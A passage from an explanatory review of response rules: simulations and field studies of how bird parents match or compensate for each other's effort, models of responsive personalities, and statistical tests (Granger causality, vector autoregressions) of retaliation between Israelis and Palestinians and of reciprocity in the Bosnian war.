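The field experiments are hard to reconcile with the simulations, in which no pair combined compensation with steady, equal care. When one simulated sex compensated and the other matched, the compensating sex ended up doing most of the feeding. Female flycatchers compensated and males didn't, yet the females were feeding no more often than the males before the experiment. Blue tits also share the work about equally between the sexes. Two simulated parents that both compensated shared the work equally only when both swung between feeding at the maximum rate and not feeding at all.

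Removing a partner and playing begging calls may measure different parts of the same rule. A bird could match small changes in its partner's work but compensate when the partner disappears and the chicks are starving. None of the S-shaped rules in the simulation can do this, because each one either rises or falls throughout. Researchers could test for such a rule by changing one parent's work by several different amounts in the same species. So far, the simulations show that matching can sustain cooperation, but not that it does so in birds that have been seen to compensate.

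### When only some individuals respond

The female flycatchers also differed from one another in how strongly they responded, whereas in Zheng and colleagues' simulations nearly all the birds of one sex ended up with the same rule. Models that produce lasting differences within a population usually rely on the pattern mentioned at the start, in which responding has drawbacks and becomes less worthwhile as more individuals do it.

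*Evolutionary emergence of responsive and unresponsive personalities* (Wolf, van Doorn and Weissing, 2008) presents a model of two feeding patches. In its example, the first animal to find out which patch is better gains 0.5 before costs, and the gain falls to zero once enough others do the same. If the cost is 0.2, the population settles at 32 percent responsive, whether none or all of the animals are responsive at the start.

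*Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* gives an example with three birds and two places to fish. The first place always has 4 fish, while the second has 2 on poor days and 8 on rich days. In equilibrium, one bird always goes to the first place, one always goes to the second, and the third, the responsive bird, looks before choosing. On poor days the responsive bird shares the 4 fish at the first place, and on rich days it shares the 8 at the second. All three birds eat 2 fish on a poor day and 4 on a rich day, so the responsive bird does no better than the others.

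The same thing happens in a large flock with the same amount of food per bird. Suppose one day in three is rich, and the unresponsive birds divide equally between the two places. The table shows the average number of fish a bird eats per day, before subtracting any loss from looking.

| Share of responsive birds | Responsive bird eats | Unresponsive bird eats | Gain from responding |
|---|---|---|---|
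| Almost none | 3.56 | 2.67 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 3.23 | 2.60 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 2.96 | 2.59 | 0.37 |
| One third | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 |

If a bird loses the equivalent of 0.4 fish by looking, the responsive share settles at about 19 percent. If it loses more than 0.89 fish, no bird should look. When a moderate share of the birds are responsive, they leave the others slightly worse off than if none responded, because they crowd whichever place is better that day.

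Biologists could test another of the model's predictions. When birds lose almost nothing by looking, the share that always go to the first place depends only on how good the other place is on its rich days. If the other place had one fish for every three birds on its poor days, instead of two fish, the share that always go to the first place should stay at 33 percent. The share that always go to the other should fall from 33 to 20 percent, and the responsive share should rise to 47 percent.

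None of this explains why the same individuals keep responding. The averages would be the same if every bird looked on some days and not on others. Wolf and colleagues propose that responding gets easier with practice, and show that even a tiny improvement is enough to divide the population into animals that usually respond and animals that usually don't. *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* instead explains the consistency by small physical differences between animals. In equilibrium, responding and not responding are equally good, so a very small difference can decide which an animal does. This would fit the finding that measurable physical differences explain only 3 to 8 percent of the differences in animals' personalities.

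### Watching other animals

In *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (McNamara, Stephens and colleagues, 2008), individuals respond to their partners instead of the food supply. In the model's game, as described in *Study Shows How We Evolved Different Personalities* (Zyga, 2008), one player decides whether to trust the other, who can then honour that trust or take advantage of it. The first player can give up some of its payoff to find out how the other has behaved before.

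Suppose a player gains 1 by trusting a trustworthy partner, loses 1 by trusting an untrustworthy one, and gets 0 by refusing to trust. If a share h of partners are trustworthy, a player who always trusts gets 2h − 1 on average. A player who gives up k to check each partner, and trusts only the trustworthy ones, gets h − k on average. Checking is better than always trusting if k is less than 1 − h, and better than never trusting if k is less than h. If k is 0.2, checking is the best of the three only when between 20 and 80 percent of partners are trustworthy, because checking reveals little when partners are nearly all alike.

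McNamara and colleagues found that differences in trustworthiness make it worthwhile for some individuals to check their partners, and that this checking helps to maintain the differences.

*Recent models for adaptive personality differences* describes a similar result for fights over food or territory, in the game that biologists call hawk-dove. A hawk fights and a dove retreats, and two hawks risk injury, so the game resembles Chicken. If all the animals choose at random with the same probabilities, an animal learns nothing useful by watching a rival's earlier fights. Once animals differ in how often they fight, watching helps, because a watcher can retreat from a likely hawk and fight a likely dove. Being predictable then helps too, since watchers retreat from an animal that has always fought. The population ends up with some animals that always fight, some that always retreat, and some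 that watch and respond.

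## Retaliation in armed conflict

Researchers studying a war cannot temporarily remove one side to see what the other does, as biologists can with a pair of nesting parents, so they work from dated records of attacks and deaths. In a long conflict, both sides may be retaliating, one may retaliate while the other attacks on its own schedule, or neither may be responding to the other. People often call such conflicts "cycles of violence", which implies that both sides retaliate. The tests described here concern timing and have no bearing on who is to blame.

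### Forecasting one side's attacks from the other's

The usual test, which the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969, compares two forecasts. A researcher first forecasts side A's attacks from A's past attacks, then forecasts them again using side B's past attacks as well. If the second forecast is better, B's attacks "Granger-cause" A's. The researcher has to include A's past attacks in the first forecast because violence comes in bursts. If A attacks every day for a week, an attack by B early in the week will come before several of A's, whether or not A was responding to it.

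Let A(t) be the number of people A kills on day t, and B(t) the number B kills. The forecast is

A(t) = c + γ₁A(t − 1) + … + γ_q A(t − q) + β₁B(t − 1) + … + β_q B(t − q) + u(t),

where c is a constant, q is the number of past days included, and u(t) is the part that the forecast gets wrong. Each β is a kind of response slope. If β₁ is 0.2, A kills one more person than expected for every five that B killed the day before. If B's past attacks don't help to predict A's, all the true β's are zero, and the test asks whether the estimates are too far from zero to be due to chance. A second equation, with A and B swapped, does the same for B. Statisticians call the pair a vector autoregression.

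One side's past attacks can help forecast the other side's attacks even if the other side isn't responding to them. In a draft of *The Cycle of Violence?*, a study of Israeli-Palestinian violence, Jaeger and Paserman (2005) discuss the case of a side that attacks first because it expects to be attacked. Its attack appears earlier in the record, although the other side's plans prompted it. They think this is unlikely to explain their own results. Their equation also uses only attacks from the previous day or earlier, so it misses any retaliation within hours.

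### Deaths in the second intifada

In the published version, Jaeger and Paserman (2008) applied the test to the second intifada, a Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000. They used records from B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation that lists every death on both sides with its date and circumstances. By January 2005, when their data end, the conflict had killed more than 3,200 Palestinians and about 1,000 Israelis. They measured Israeli violence by Palestinian deaths and Palestinian violence by Israeli deaths, and looked back 14 days.

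They found that Israel responded to Palestinian violence in a predictable way, but found no evidence that Palestinians responded to Israeli violence. If past Israeli deaths did not predict Palestinian deaths, estimates at least as far from zero as theirs would occur 4 percent of the time. For past Palestinian deaths as a predictor of Israeli deaths, the figure was 23 percent, well above the customary 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance. In the draft, which looked back only seven days, the probability of Palestinian deaths was about 7 percentage points higher on the day after a day with Israeli deaths, and 8.5 points higher on the fourth day after.

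Jaeger and Paserman also estimated that, in the long run, one Israeli death led to 2.19 more Palestinian deaths (standard error 1.15) and one Palestinian death led to 0.25 more Israeli deaths (standard error 0.15). *The Cycle of Violence in the Second Intifada*, a later reanalysis by Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock, quotes these figures. The estimated Israeli response is about nine times as large, but both 95 percent confidence intervals just include zero (roughly −0.1 to 4.4 and −0.04 to 0.54). On this measure, the evidence that Palestinians responded is nearly as strong as the evidence that Israel did.

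Treating each side as a single player may also be misleading. In *Israel, the Palestinian Factions, and the Cycle of Violence*, Jaeger and Paserman divided Israeli deaths by the group that claimed the attack. Deaths in attacks claimed by groups linked to Fatah, the ruling Palestinian party, predicted later Palestinian deaths, but those in attacks claimed by Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad and other factions did not.

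### How a response can go unnoticed

An invented example shows why a side that always responds can fail the test. Suppose A attacks on days 1, 8, 15 and 22, killing one, ten, one and ten people respectively. The table gives four ways B might respond.

| B's response to each attack | Days on which B kills someone |
|---|---|
| Attacks the next day | 2, 9, 16, 23 |
| Attacks once, as soon as it is able to | 4, 9, 21, 27 |
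| Fires rockets the next day, which kill no one | None |
| Attacks twice after a small attack, holds back after a large one | 3, 5, 16, 20 |

The test would easily detect the next-day response. When B attacks as soon as it can, the delays are 3, 1, 6 and 5 days. The delays all differ, so knowing when A attacked helps little in predicting the day B will attack. B could produce the same record by ignoring A and attacking on one random day each week.

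According to Asali and colleagues, irregular delays in Palestinian retaliation are to be expected because Israel restricted Palestinians' movement and stopped many attacks, and because many Palestinians acted on their own rather than under a single command. Israel had one command and could strike quickly.

The rockets do not appear in a record of deaths. In the last row, revenge and deterrence cancel out. If B also attacks about once a week when A is quiet, its four attacks in four weeks are no more than usual, and a test that records only whether A attacked will show no response. Jaeger and Paserman note in their draft that they can estimate only the net effect of revenge, deterrence and any damage to the other side's ability to attack. Deterrence can also work before anyone attacks. If A stays quiet because it knows that B would retaliate, the record contains no attacks by A for B to respond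 to.

### Counting rockets as well as deaths

In *Both Sides Retaliate in the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict* (2010), Johannes Haushofer, Anat Biletzki and Nancy Kanwisher raised the problem of unrecorded responses. They covered eight years and counted launches of Qassam rockets, which militants fired from Gaza into Israel, as well as deaths. According to Discover's *Israel and Palestine are Both Fighting Back...?*, the 3,645 recorded launches killed 15 people, or one for every 243 rockets. If Palestinians had answered every Israeli attack with a rocket, a study that counted only deaths would have missed nearly all of those responses.

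With the rockets included, both sides were more likely to attack in the days after a death on their own side, and the Israeli responses were larger. Israel did not noticeably retaliate for the rocket launches themselves, perhaps because so few killed anyone.

The two studies also differ in the years they cover and in how far back they look. Haushofer and colleagues looked back 4 days for Israeli deaths, 5 for Palestinian deaths and 22 for rocket launches. The extra years alone probably don't explain the different conclusions, because Asali and colleagues extended Jaeger and Paserman's data on deaths to the end of 2007, still looked back 14 days, and again found no significant Palestinian response with the standard test. In a column for VoxEU, Jaeger and Paserman listed non-lethal violence among the factors they still wanted to study.

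### Does the conflict stay the same long enough to test?

Golan and Rosenblatt (2011), in *Revisiting the statistical analysis of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, questioned the statistics behind the finding that both sides retaliate. They suggested that the records might not be stationary, meaning that the typical level of violence might change over time. If so, the two sides could appear to respond to each other even if each was following its own plans. Both sides kill few people during a ceasefire and many in a month of heavy fighting, so one side's attacks would help to predict the other's even without retaliation.

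Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher (2011), in *Reply to Golan et al*, answered that they had tested for stationarity with the standard Dickey-Fuller test, which supported it. They had also allowed each year to have its own level of violence, using years rather than political events because any choice of events would be arbitrary. They maintained that both sides retaliate.

This answers only part of the objection. The Dickey-Fuller test checks whether a series wanders without returning to its usual level, and a series can pass the test and still have quiet and violent months. Separate levels for each year can't account for changes within a year, such as the ceasefire from 29 June to 19 August 2003, when violence on both sides fell almost to zero. Jaeger and Paserman allowed for such changes by dividing the conflict into seven phases, a division they admit is somewhat arbitrary, and still found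 a response only on the Israeli side.

Golan and Rosenblatt also objected that the forecast errors don't follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, which the usual tests rely on in small samples. No Israelis died on 81 percent of days and no Palestinians on 39 percent, while a few days had very many deaths. According to Asali and colleagues, Golan and Rosenblatt proposed using the square root of each day's deaths. This turns 1, 4 and 25 deaths into 1, 2 and 5, so a large bombing has less influence on the result.

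### The same deaths in other models

Asali and colleagues reanalyzed Jaeger and Paserman's records of deaths, without the rocket data, and reproduced the original results. They then varied the model. The table gives the probability of getting estimates at least as far from zero as these if there were no response.

| Model | Israeli response | Palestinian response |
|---|---|---|
| Original equation, 14 days | 0.04 | 0.23 |
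| Original equation, 8 days | 0.027 | 0.072 |
| Zero-inflated Poisson, 14 days | Significant | 0.011 |
| Zero-inflated ordered probit, 14 days | 0.16 | 0.081 |

The two zero-inflated models allow for the many days without deaths, some of which fell during truces when nobody was trying to attack. The Poisson model treats deaths as a count, while the ordered probit treats them as a rough indication of how aggressive a side was that day. Jaeger and Paserman had reported that a zero-inflated Poisson model made little difference, but Asali and colleagues found a clear Palestinian response when they used one. In the ordered probit, neither response is significant at the 5 percent level, and the Israeli one is weaker. The original contrast between the two sides therefore depends heavily on the choice of model.

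Some of their other evidence for a Palestinian response is less convincing. They dropped every past day whose estimate was smaller than its standard error and found a significant result when they tested the rest. But this procedure keeps the days that look most like responses. If there were no response and the 14 estimates were independent, four or five days would remain by chance, and a test of those days would be significant at the 5 percent level about half the time.

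They also attribute the original result partly to the unusual distribution of deaths. In their simulations without any Palestinian response, a test that should wrongly detect one 5 percent of the time did so 10.6 percent of the time. A test that detects responses too often can't explain why Jaeger and Paserman found no Palestinian response, but it does cast some doubt on the Israeli response, for which the simulated false positive rate was 8.9 percent.

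A better argument uses the sum of the β's. The standard test asks whether any of the 14 differs from zero, which works poorly if a response is spread thinly over many days. Asali and colleagues define a "kill-ratio", the number of people a side eventually kills for each death it suffers if the other side doesn't strike back:

k = (sum of the β's) / (1 − sum of the γ's).

The denominator accounts for the tendency of a side's attacks to be followed by more of its own. In the original 14-day model, k is 1.32 for Israel and 0.094 for the Palestinians, and both are significant. So Jaeger and Paserman's own equation provides some evidence of a small Palestinian response.

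If both sides did respond, the cycle was too weak to sustain itself. Jaeger and Paserman explain in their draft that when two sides take turns, violence escalates if the product of their response slopes is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With the kill-ratios as slopes, the product is 1.32 × 0.094, or about 0.12. Israeli retaliation for one Israeli death, and the Palestinian response to it, would lead to about 0.12 more Israeli deaths. The next round would add hardly any, so something else must have kept the violence going.

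### Short episodes in Gaza

*Mostly Deterred* (Abrahams, Berman and colleagues, 2020) studied a later period with more precise records. It used United Nations security reports of 16,475 rockets and mortars fired from Gaza and 8,653 Israeli airstrikes between June 2007 and December 2014, many of them timed to within five minutes. A vector autoregression showed that each side responded to the other's attacks, and in related estimates fire from Gaza stayed above its usual level for almost 50 days after an airstrike.

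They then divided the attacks into episodes separated by at least two days of calm. They chose two days because nearly all the reprisals came within that time in a separate set of attacks that an Israeli research centre had linked to a particular provocation. There were 312 episodes, and more than half lasted less than a day. Militants in Gaza started 284 of the 312. Israel retaliated in 101 of these and didn't in the other 183. After 82 of the 101 retaliations, or 81 percent, the militants fired again within two days.

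Israel was more likely to retaliate when attacks involved more barrages or longer-range rockets. Retaliation was about 37 percentage points more likely if the opening attacks included a Grad, which has a longer range than the Qassam. A side that ignores small attacks and answers large ones is responsive, although it leaves most attacks unanswered.

Abrahams and colleagues conclude that the two sides respond to each other within episodes but that retaliation in one episode doesn't cause the next. They argue that if it did, the side that was fired on last would tend to fire first the next time. But the militants fired last in 85 percent of episodes and also fired first in 91 percent. This pattern held when they required 7 or 14 days of calm between episodes.

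The 81 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often the militants fired again when Israel hadn't struck. They fired on 47 percent of all days. If they had chosen those days at random, they would have fired within two days of 72 percent of airstrikes (1 − 0.53²). Abrahams and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't estimate what would have happened if Israel had never retaliated.

The standard test can mislead. In 46 of 100 simulated data sets in which each side responds only to the previous day's attack, the test also found that airstrikes predicted fire from Gaza two days later. The likely reason is that the simulated militants always pause for a day after an opening attack but may start a new episode immediately after a counter-retaliation. If there was an airstrike two days ago, yesterday's rocket was probably a counter-retaliation, so the airstrike helps predict today's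 fire without causing it.

*Atypical Violence and Conflict Dynamics* (Weiss, Tsur and colleagues, 2022) compares violence in Jerusalem around the murder of a Palestinian child with violence around two deadly but more typical events. Its method searches for the dates on which the rate of violence changed, so it doesn't assume a fixed delay between an event and the response.

### Reciprocity and pressure in Bosnia

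Retaliation is a response with a positive slope, because more violence from one side brings more from the other. A side may instead become more cooperative when others use force against it. Goldstein and Pevehouse (1997), in *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation*, tested for both responses in the Bosnian war. They used software-coded records of events from 1992 to 1995 to measure how hostile or cooperative each party was towards each other party each week.

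Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility. In the opposite pattern, called inverse response or bullying, a party cooperates after others punish it or becomes more hostile after others cooperate. Reciprocity has a positive response slope, like that of birds that match their partner's effort, while inverse response has a negative slope, like that of birds that compensate.

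Some responses involved three parties. After NATO punished Serb forces, those forces became more cooperative towards the Bosnian government, an inverse response directed at a party that hadn't carried out the punishment. When Serb forces attacked the Bosnian government, outside powers responded in kind on its behalf by becoming more hostile to the Serb forces. A study of only the Serb forces and the Bosnian government would have missed NATO's role in both patterns, and the Serb forces might have seemed to change course for no reason.

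The order of events is again weaker evidence than an experiment. Serb forces may have cooperated after NATO's actions for some other reason, such as losing territory in the same weeks. Weekly records also can't show the order of events within a week, so a quick response could appear to happen at the same time as the action that prompted it.
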